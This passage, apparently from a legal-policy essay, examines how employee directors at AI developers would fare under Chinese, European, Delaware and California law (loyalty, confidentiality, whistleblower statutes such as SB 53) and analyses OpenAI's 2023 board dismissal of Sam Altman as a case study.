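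Employee directors have the same duties of loyalty and diligence as other directors. Article 181 forbids them to reveal company secrets without authority, with no exception for disclosures to the union or employee congress that elected them. The regulator's model articles for listed companies limit executives and employee directors together to half the board. This limit treats employee directors as insiders rather than as independent checks on the managers, which is fair in one respect, since they work for the people they supervise.

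### AI developers outside the United States

The Chinese rule covers some important AI developers. iFlytek, which makes the Spark language models, is a mainland company listed in Shenzhen with far more than 300 employees, so it must have an employee director. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is a mainland company listed in Hong Kong. It is also above the threshold, so it needs an employee representative on its board of directors or its board of supervisors. These representatives have the same duties under the Company Law as every other director or supervisor.

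The rule does not apply to the boards of the listed parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax. These parents are Cayman Islands companies, so China's Company Law does not govern who sits on their boards. Their mainland subsidiaries may need employee directors, but those directors would not necessarily see the group's plans for a new model. DeepSeek is privately held and had fewer than 300 staff, according to press reports in early 2025.

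Most of Europe's best-known AI model developers are too small, or have the wrong legal form, to be required to have employee directors. Mistral AI in Paris was set up as a simplified joint-stock company, a form exempt from the compulsory French rule however many people the company employs. Its articles must still name the body at which works committee delegates exercise their rights. Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs in Germany had fewer than 500 employees in 2025. DeepL, the translation company in Cologne, is an SE, so its employees' right to board seats depends on its agreement or the fallback rules, not simply on its current size.

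SAP, a European company (SE), is large enough to have employee directors, and they hold half the seats on its supervisory board. It trains AI models for business data, but it is mainly a software company and does not compete to build the most capable general models. SAP therefore shows that a company can develop AI with employees on its board, but it offers little evidence of how such directors would handle a dangerous release.

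Google DeepMind in London is much closer to that situation, but British law does not require employee directors. Its parent company is American, which would limit the value of an employee seat even if British law did require one. If an American developer's Danish subsidiary had 35 employees for three years, those employees could elect at least two directors to the subsidiary's board, but the parent's board would still make the final decisions about the group's models.

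## The law that would bind an employee director at an American AI developer

Neither federal nor Delaware law gives employees seats on company boards, and none of the main American AI developers lets its staff elect a director. The first employee director at one of these companies would therefore work under rules that judges developed for directors chosen by investors.

### Who chooses the boards now

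The law of the state where a company incorporates governs its directors' duties, even if its offices are elsewhere. Most of the main developers have their head offices in California but incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery specialises in company disputes and decides them without a jury. The table shows where each company had incorporated by 2025 and whether its shares trade publicly.

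| Developer | State | Public benefit corporation? | Listed? | Who controls board elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware | Yes | Since November 2026 | A trust, for most seats; the founders, for the rest |
| OpenAI | Delaware | Yes | Private in 2025 | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Delaware | No | Yes | Its two founders, with just over half the votes |
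| Meta | Delaware | No | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Texas | No | Since June 2026 | Elon Musk has significant voting power |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The figure for Zuckerberg comes from Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and the date of SpaceX's listing comes from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

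Anthropic comes closest to giving its staff a formal say. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. A single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) describes them as people whom nobody can outvote. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove most of the directors.

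*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that employees hold Class E shares, which vote only on specified protections. The trust and the founders can elect every director between them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees may therefore matter in a dispute between the founders and the trust, but they cannot elect a director by themselves.

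### Loyalty, and secrecy as part of it

Delaware directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and all its shareholders. The law firm Weil stresses that this applies even to a director whom one shareholder appointed under a contract. An employee director would likewise owe no special duty to the staff.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may serve the employees' interests only as far as doing so also serves the shareholders in the long run. In 2010, for example, the Court of Chancery refused to let the founders of the website craigslist defend their company's community-service culture at the shareholders' expense. A director of Meta who opposed a site closure would have to explain why it was bad for Meta, whereas a German director could oppose it because it hurt the workforce.

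Delaware's corporation statute, unlike Germany's, has no section on board secrecy. Judges treat secrecy as part of a director's duty of loyalty, and companies usually add a code of conduct that directors agree to follow. Most company charters waive damages against directors who were merely careless, but Delaware does not allow a waiver for disloyalty, so a director who leaks on purpose cannot rely on the usual waiver.

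*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012) is the most detailed opinion on a dissenting director who leaked. By 2011, Shocking Technologies was running out of money. Simon Michael, who represented a group of investors on its board, thought the chief executive was asking for too much pay and dominated the other directors. He wanted a second board seat for his group. To get it, he urged Littelfuse, the only remaining potential investor, to withhold $3 million, and told it that nobody else was ready to invest.

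Noble held that Michael had been disloyal, even if he sincerely wanted a better board, because a director may not risk the company's survival to win an argument. Michael paid no damages, since Littelfuse invested anyway and the company could not prove a loss. Noble also refused to make him pay the company's legal fees, partly because he worried that a majority could use such orders to silence dissenters. He wrote that a board majority may not "muzzle" a colleague whose views it dislikes, and that dissenters may share their concerns, though generally not confidential information, with other shareholders.

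The Court of Chancery vacated the ruling on 29 May 2015, so a company could not cite it as a precedent, though it could still cite the older loyalty cases on which Noble relied. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* had already pointed out that the case had limited reach because Michael's leak was not about wrongdoing.

A director who takes proof of a crime to an authority is in a much better position than Michael was. Delaware judges consider it disloyal for a director to knowingly let a company break the law for profit, so it would be odd to treat reporting the crime as disloyal too. But there seems to be no leading Delaware case on the point. The argument also would not help a director who reveals that managers have lawfully cut a model's safety tests to three weeks.

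### What nominee directors may tell their sponsors

Delaware judges have let directors nominated by an investor share a good deal of what they learn on the board with that investor. Many of the cases are about whether a company can keep its lawyers' advice from the investor during a lawsuit, which the judges decide by asking whether the investor is inside the "circle of confidentiality". Fioravanti (2024) gives the leading summary in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al.*

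In Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs (2000), a German firm owned half of an American company, and the firm's chief executive sat on the company's board. The company would let him inspect its records only if he promised not to tell the German firm what he found. The court rejected the condition. Unless his two roles conflicted, his duty to the German firm required him to share what he found with it.

In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), Jason Kalisman was a director of a hotel company and had co-founded an investment firm that owned 13.9% of it. The judge wrote that when a director is understood to represent a shareholder, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. The judge did not have to apply this to Kalisman's firm, because Kalisman had promised not to share legally privileged information with it.

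In Hyde Park v. FairXchange (2023), the rule helped a dissenter. Ira Weiss managed two venture funds that had a contractual right, shared with other investors, to choose a director of FairXchange. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase offered to buy the company, Weiss wanted to look for alternatives. The other directors allegedly shut him out of the talks and planned his removal with friendly investors, according to the law firm McCarter. After the sale, the funds sued for the fair value of their shares, and FairXchange tried to make them destroy privileged information that Weiss had given them. The court sided with the funds because Weiss had "only one brain" and could not know something as a director but forget it as a fund manager.

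Fioravanti's own case, which involved the gene-sequencing toolmaker Illumina, shows the limit. Companies controlled by the investor Carl Icahn owned about 1.4% of Illumina. They nominated Andrew Teno, an employee of another Icahn company, to the board, and shareholders elected him in May 2023. Teno gave Icahn confidential board material, including legal advice, and Icahn's companies used it in a lawsuit against other Illumina directors. Fioravanti ordered that material struck from the complaint.

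He held that a director may share confidential information with a shareholder that chose the director by contract or by its own voting power. The same applies to a shareholder that the director controls or to which the director owes fiduciary duties, which are legal duties of loyalty like a trustee's. Icahn's companies had only nominated Teno, who was merely an employee within the group and had agreed to a code of conduct that forbade him to pass on confidential information. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected Icahn's attempt at an early appeal in *Icahn Partners, LCP v. DeSouza* (2024) without ruling on the test itself.

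California courts may be stricter. The National Law Review's *California And Vice Chancellor Laster Are 180˚ Apart* (2023) contrasts Hyde Park with Coley v. Eskaton, a California case about disclosures by a nonprofit's director. Delaware law would still govern the duties of a Delaware company's directors, but a California court might apply its own rules on legal privilege.

### Could a workforce be a sponsor?

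The sponsors in these cases were all shareholders, though a workforce that elects a director is somewhat like an investor with a nominee. Under Delaware law, shareholders elect directors, so a staff ballot that carries no shareholder votes is only a recommendation unless someone with enough votes has promised to follow it. Without such a promise, the winner of the ballot would be in Teno's position, nominated by one group and elected by another.

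The workforce would have a better claim if it held a class of shares with the right to elect a director. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) says the test can be met either by having the power to appoint the director or control the election, or by having a separate fiduciary relationship with the director. Such a share class would meet the first condition, but Anthropic's Class E shares would not, because they do not elect directors. A director who was also a trustee of a trust holding the staff's shares might meet the second, much as Weiss did by managing his funds.

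A large workforce is also harder to treat as a sponsor. In Hyde Park the judge asked whether the company could reasonably expect the nominee to keep information from the sponsor. It plainly could not when the nominee ran the sponsor. But a company with 5,000 employees is much less likely to have expected all of them to hear its merger plans. A court would probably accept a handful of trustees as a sponsor much more readily than the whole workforce.

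Sponsors also face restrictions. Fioravanti notes that a sponsor may not pass the information on, and that insider trading law treats it as an insider. Many employees of AI developers own shares in their company, so anyone the director told about a secret acquisition would have to stop trading. Even full sponsor status would let the director consult colleagues but not warn a regulator or the public.

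American law is more lenient about disclosing inside information than the EU rule applied to Grøngaard and Bang. In Dirks v. SEC (1983), a former officer of an insurance group told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the group's assets were largely fraudulent. Dirks investigated and discussed his findings with clients, some of whom sold their shares. The Supreme Court held that the officer had not broken insider-trading law, because he wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing personally, and that Dirks therefore had not broken it either. An employee director with the same motive should be able to rely on this ruling against a charge of tipping, but not against a claim for breach of confidentiality.

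### Getting information, and losing access to it

A single Delaware director has stronger rights to documents than a German one, who needs a majority of the supervisory board to inspect the company's books. Fioravanti describes the Delaware right as essentially unlimited, and it extends to legal advice given to the board. If the managers refuse, section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets the director ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection for any purpose reasonably related to the director's position. The company must then prove that the purpose is improper. A director who suspects false expense claims can therefore get the receipts without persuading any colleague, and may use an expert to help read them.

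The board can restrict access to its lawyers' advice in three situations:

- The director agreed to the restriction in advance.
- The board openly set up a special committee without the director, and the committee has its own lawyers.
- The director and the company have become such clear opponents that the director can no longer expect the board's lawyers to be acting for them.

The last of these is a problem for a director who wants to raise the alarm, because telling the board about a plan to go to a regulator gives it a reason to withhold its legal advice on that subject. The director would do better to ask for the advice before announcing the plan.

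A board that restricts a director's access to information must do so openly. In a 1997 case, the airline Northwest had adopted a defence against its shareholder KLM without inviting KLM's directors on the Northwest board to the meeting. The court ordered Northwest to hand over information about those discussions. Weil explains, with reference to Hyde Park, that the majority and the company's lawyers cannot simply exclude a dissenting director.

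### Caremark, Marchand and the duty to act on warning signs

Directors who ignore misconduct can also be liable in Delaware. In re Caremark (1996) established that a board must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to its attention. In Stone v. Ritter (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no attempt to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. The directors must have known that they were not doing their job, so carelessness alone is not enough.

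For two decades, shareholders who claimed that directors had failed to monitor their company rarely got past the first hearing. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made it somewhat easier. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular way of getting reports on the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' lawsuit go ahead. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to make some effort to monitor it.

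A shareholder could similarly argue that preventing catastrophic misuse is mission critical for a company whose only product is powerful AI. The argument is strongest when a law sets safety requirements. Judges in these cases look mainly for violations of law that directors ignored, and they are reluctant to hold directors liable for accepting a lawful business risk, even a foolish one. A board that knowingly approves three weeks of lawful tests is therefore fairly safe from liability.

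An employee director may be more exposed to liability than other directors because colleagues tell them things. If an engineer shows the director proof that managers have falsified test results, the director has seen a warning sign that the rest of the board has not. The director satisfies most of the duty by raising it with the board and insisting that the minutes record it. An outvoted director does not have to take the evidence outside the company, but should not help to hide it.

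### The balancing duty in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so section 365 of the Delaware statute requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

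This helps an employee director inside the boardroom. At Meta, a director who wants longer safety tests has to explain how the tests would protect the company, for instance from lawsuits or lost customers. At Anthropic, the director can simply argue that the model endangers people, and colleagues cannot dismiss that as irrelevant to their job. Employees are also among the people the company affects.

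Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to illustrate what the form is meant to change. Twitter's directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing could have breached their duties. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), which reports this example, also cites experts who say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

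The duty is hard to enforce. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue. Shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a company as valuable as Anthropic, a few long-serving employees could probably reach the $2 million threshold with their own stock.

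The balancing duty does not allow an employee director to leak confidential information. It sets out what the board must weigh when it manages the company, and a single director who disagrees with the result does not gain the board's power to disclose that information. A public-spirited motive would still help show that the director had acted in good faith.

### Losing the seat and losing the job

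A Delaware board cannot remove one of its own members. That power belongs to the shareholders, who can normally remove a director by majority vote without giving a reason. If the board has staggered terms, they usually need cause.

Courts have a much smaller role in removing directors than in Germany. Shocking Technologies asked the Court of Chancery to remove Michael under its general powers, but the judge dismissed the claim (Rennie, 2012, *Court Dismisses Claim Seeking Removal of Director*). Under the statute, a court can remove a director only after a conviction for a related felony or a judgment of disloyalty. It must also find that the director acted in bad faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm.

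How much this protects a director depends on who holds the votes. Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta, so an employee director who accused him of misconduct would keep the seat only as long as he allowed it. If a separate class of shares elects the director, only that class can remove the director without cause, which is a further reason for staff to want their own class of shares. The shareholders as a whole could still remove the director for cause, and a deliberate leak might well qualify.

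An employee director's job would be less secure than their board seat. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. No American statute matches the German ban on disadvantaging employee directors because of their office. A chief executive who disliked a director's questions could therefore dismiss them from their job, and the director would normally forfeit any unvested shares. Delaware also lets companies set qualifications for directors, so a director whose seat was reserved for current employees might lose the seat as well.

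### Whistleblower law: director, employee or both?

American whistleblower law is a collection of separate statutes, most of which protect people only in their jobs. An employee director therefore has to check whether each statute protects them as a director or only as an employee.

| Law | Protects the person as | Who may receive the report | Covers lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
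| SEC rule against gagging | Director and employee | The SEC | No |
| Dodd-Frank ban on retaliation | Employee | The SEC | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employee of a listed company | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors and internal investigators | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 1107 | Anyone | Federal law enforcement | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone, but only against trade-secret claims | Officials and lawyers, in confidence | No |
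| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employee | Public agencies, supervisors and internal investigators | No |
| California's SB 53 | Employee responsible for serious safety risks | California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares, including those of private companies. Its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder an individual from telling it about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Because the rule protects "an individual", it covers directors, so a board's code of conduct cannot lawfully stop a director from contacting the SEC about a possible violation. The rule also lets the SEC's staff talk to a company's director without going through the company's lawyers. It makes an exception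 for much of what lawyers learn from their clients.

The violation has to concern securities, but not necessarily accounting. If managers tell investors that every new model gets three months of safety tests and then test for only three weeks, they may have misled investors about something important. The director could report that to the SEC even though no law required the longer tests.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, but it limits awards to directors. A director normally gets nothing for passing on allegations that someone else brought them, or facts they learned through the company's own compliance process. The limit does not apply if the report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors, if the company is obstructing an investigation, or once 120 days have passed since the director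 told the audit committee or the chief legal officer. The limit makes sense because directors should not profit from warnings they were supposed to act on. Directors who cannot receive an award are still free to report.

Dodd-Frank, the 2010 statute behind the award programme, also forbids retaliation, but only by employers against employees. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee director who tells only the board is not protected.

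The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 fills part of that gap. Section 806 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules, including reports to a supervisor or someone in the company with power to investigate. The employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation. In Murray v. UBS (2024), the Supreme Court held that employees do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate, only that the report contributed to the dismissal. Anthropic's staff now have this protection because the company is listed.

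Section 806 protects an employee director's job but not the board seat, so it does not help a director whom shareholders vote off the board for reporting a fraud. Section 1107 of the same Act is broader. It makes it a crime to harm anyone, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. It covers directors and private companies, but only a prosecutor can enforce it.

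None of these laws protects a director who goes to a newspaper. Boeing fired two auditors who spoke to a Seattle paper, and in Tides v. Boeing (2011) the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect leaks to the press. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers, so an American director has no equivalent of the European balancing test in Heinisch and Halet.

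### California's general statute and SB 53

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law. It applies to both private and listed companies, and it covers reports made inside the company. If the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation. A report of false expense claims would usually qualify, since such claims are a form of fraud.

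The section does not apply when an employer enforces rules on trade secrets, which could matter if the evidence includes a model's technical details. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act partly makes up for this by giving any individual immunity from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The Act does not mention claims for breach of a director's duty of loyalty.

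SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, is the only one of these statutes written for AI developers. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If managers promise three months of tests in the framework but run only three weeks of them, they have probably broken the law, and an employee could also report them under section 1102.5.

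The more unusual part of SB 53 protects reports about conduct that breaks no law. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of several ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The German whistleblower act has no comparable provision.

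However, this part of SB 53 protects only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee director who runs safety tests is covered, but one who works in sales probably is not, although both read the same board papers. The salesperson could argue that a board member is responsible for managing the company's risks, but the statute refers to the responsibilities of an employee, and a court would probably not count a board seat as part of the job.

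SB 53 also covers only reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, and it does not stop shareholders from voting a director off the board.

SB 53 may help an employee director more as a recipient of warnings than as a whistleblower. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses. An employee director would therefore receive safety staff's warnings officially, without anyone having to risk approaching them privately. The rest of the board would receive the warnings too, so it could not later answer a Caremark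 claim by saying that nobody had told it.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors at AI companies who report violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, it would cover employees outside the safety team. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it lapses if it is not law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Like most of the existing statutes, it would protect an employee director's job but not their board seat.

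## OpenAI in 2023: an employee on the board who raised concerns

In autumn 2023, Ilya Sutskever sent three fellow directors of OpenAI a 52-page memo accusing its chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and staff had not elected him to the board. But he had much the same problem as an employee director who learns of misconduct. He worked for the man he was accusing, most of his evidence came from a colleague, and he owed the organisation loyalty and secrecy.

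Many of the details emerged in Musk v. Altman, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning their nonprofit mission. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 and testified in court on 11 May 2026. A week later, the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. Three of the nonprofit's six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was president and chair of the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked at a research centre on technology and security. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could remove directors, but its bylaws let a majority of the board remove them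 in writing, without a meeting or warning.

The independent directors therefore needed one more vote, and only Sutskever was likely to provide it. He said in his deposition that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because replacing Altman had not been feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer "obviously friendly" with him. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that he had also spent about a year collecting evidence.

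According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the move against Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for proof. He thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

### What the memo alleged

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He gave many examples and wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

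One example concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said this model did not need the review. Murati later testified that she did not believe Altman had been telling the truth, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. An expert on nonprofit governance testified that a board cannot accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and lying about it, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyer could prove the facts (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

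Sutskever also wrote that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He accused Altman of subtly retaliating against Murati for her criticism. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the journalist Keach Hagey's reporting, describes the alleged retaliation as Altman bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she promised not to take her feedback to the board.

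Most of this would be a breach of duty to the board, or just bad management, and no American statute required the safety review. A German employee director with the same material would have had good reason to demand a board meeting but few grounds for a protected report to an authority.

The memo was also less well supported than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not speak to the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported, or to the head of human resources, and he repeated stories about executives' earlier jobs without checking them. He said that checking had not occurred to him because he fully believed Murati. In 2025 he still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He said he had learned that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo named people the directors might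 want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

The independent directors relied on more than the memo. Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's report on the trial. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, adds that Altman told the board the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner also accused Altman of hiding from the board that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, and of giving it inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

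### Why the whole board did not see it

Sutskever gave two reasons for sending the memo only to the independent directors. He had been discussing the matter only with them, and he feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it might leak.

The second reason matters most. He was accusing two of the six directors, so telling the whole board would have meant telling those two. A German employee director would have less of this problem, because managers cannot sit on the supervisory board.

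His fear had some basis if Toner's account is right. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic. She later said that Altman responded by lying to other directors to get her off the board (Fortune, 2024). In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, which McCauley had not said. Sutskever disliked the paper and at one point supported removing Toner. With his vote, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more to remove her. If Altman had learned of the memo early, he might have been able to get a critic off the board before it dismissed him.

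Because the directors kept the memo from Altman, he also could not correct any errors in it before the vote. They could have asked an outside lawyer to interview the people it named. Each interview would have increased the risk of a leak, but the directors would have had better evidence to show the staff afterwards.

### The explanation the staff got

On 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Altman found out the next day, minutes before the announcement. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid", as *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that day. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he left the company within hours. He said that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened", according to *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board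 of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023).

Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting, but an internal memo told employees that it was not a response to malfeasance. That Sunday, the board added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but still gave no examples. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and threatened to quit if they did neither.

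According to Hagey, the directors said so little mainly because much of their evidence came from Murati and they did not want to expose her. She still worked with Altman's supporters, and the memo alleged that he had already retaliated against her once, so fear of retaliation is a plausible reason for keeping the memo and her screenshots private.

But as Mowshowitz points out, it does not explain why the board failed to give Murati its reasons when it asked her to take over. She had heard them by early Monday, when she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* also reports Toner's testimony that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the dismissal before she would stay on as interim chief executive. Toner said Murati did not seem to understand that her own support would have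 done so. Murati also seemed to her uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision.

Protecting Murati did not require the directors to withhold everything, either. They had learned about ChatGPT's launch, the Startup Fund and the two unapproved changes to GPT-4 without relying on her screenshots, so they could have told the staff about any of these without revealing what she had given them.

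The duty of confidentiality explains even less. It prevents a single director from revealing board matters, but a majority can normally decide to release the organisation's own information. Legal caution may have played a part, since a detailed public accusation of lying could lead to a defamation suit, and a careful lawyer would probably have recommended a short statement. Altman texted Murati that weekend about possible "crazy lawsuits" against him, but that is weak evidence of what the board's lawyers advised.

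Haste is a better explanation for the lack of preparation. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors had a tactical reason to hide their plan from Altman until they voted, but not after they had removed him. By then they needed the staff's support, and they had no case ready and no successor committed to presenting it.

### 745 signatures

By 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and Altman returned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them all to work under Altman and Brockman. The signatories complained that the way the board acted had "jeopardized all of this work". Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

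An account that Slashdot excerpted in May 2025 attributes the staff's reaction partly to the board's failure to give clear reasons. It also mentions employees' fear of losing the chance to sell shares worth millions of dollars. The crisis put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

The employees might not have supported the board even if they had known what it knew. Murati and Sutskever knew the evidence better than almost anyone, and both signed the employees' letter. Someone could believe every allegation and still prefer Altman's return to the company's collapse. An explanation on the first day might have worked better than one on the third, because fewer employees would have committed to leaving. Even then, their shares would have given many of them a reason to want Altman back.

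Sutskever said in court that he supported Altman's return as a "Hail Mary" to save OpenAI, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*. The executives had told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman. Toner had answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission, but Sutskever firmly disagreed. He was also very unhappy about a proposal that weekend to merge with Anthropic, and recalled that the other directors viewed it more favourably.

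Sutskever denied that he had worried about his shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they had been worth. By the time of the trial, his stake was worth roughly $7 billion, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He regretted his part in the dismissal but did not retract the memo. When a lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he said no.

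### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman was back as chief executive by 22 November. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He denied trying to deceive the board and criticised how it had handled his removal. He had said earlier that he did not benefit from the Startup Fund. He testified that the dismissal felt like "an incredible betrayal", California Insider reported.

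Murati described her concerns as "completely management related", which helps Altman because it makes it harder to present the dismissal as a dispute about dangerous AI. The gaps in Sutskever's memo also help him, but they do not address Toner's complaints about what Altman told the board directly. "Misunderstandings" is a weak response to the claim that he reported three safety approvals when there had been one.

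OpenAI's new board set up a special committee under its new chair, Bret Taylor, and the economist Larry Summers. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever among others. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. By this wording, the old board did not have to dismiss him, but it may still have been entitled to. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders cannot tell which allegations the lawyers accepted. Sutskever had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but felt too far removed from the review to judge it.

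The employees who had signed the letter therefore received a conclusion but not the evidence for it. Toner gave a fuller public account in May 2024, and the depositions came after that.

### If the staff had elected Sutskever

An elected employee director would have had no more right than Sutskever to show the staff the memo, and would have had the same good reasons to keep it from Altman before the vote. Delaware's duty of loyalty would have applied to both directors. The elected director would have alerted the rest of the board in much the same way.

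The election might have mattered more after the board announced the dismissal. Sutskever was a founder and executive with no constituency to report to. An elected director would probably have known how popular Altman was and could have warned the others that a one-line explanation would not satisfy the staff. Employees might also have been more likely to believe a director they had chosen who told them, "I have seen the evidence and I voted for this." But Sutskever was a respected colleague, and he failed to persuade them when he defended the decision in person. An elected director with no examples to give might not have done much better.

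Such a director would also have been more exposed to the staff's anger. Germany requires three-quarters support for both the petition and the vote to remove an employee director, which protects against most campaigns. But if the 97% who signed OpenAI's letter had also wanted their own director out, they could have met both thresholds and removed the director over a decision whose reasons they had never heard.

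## Writing the terms of an employee seat at an AI developer

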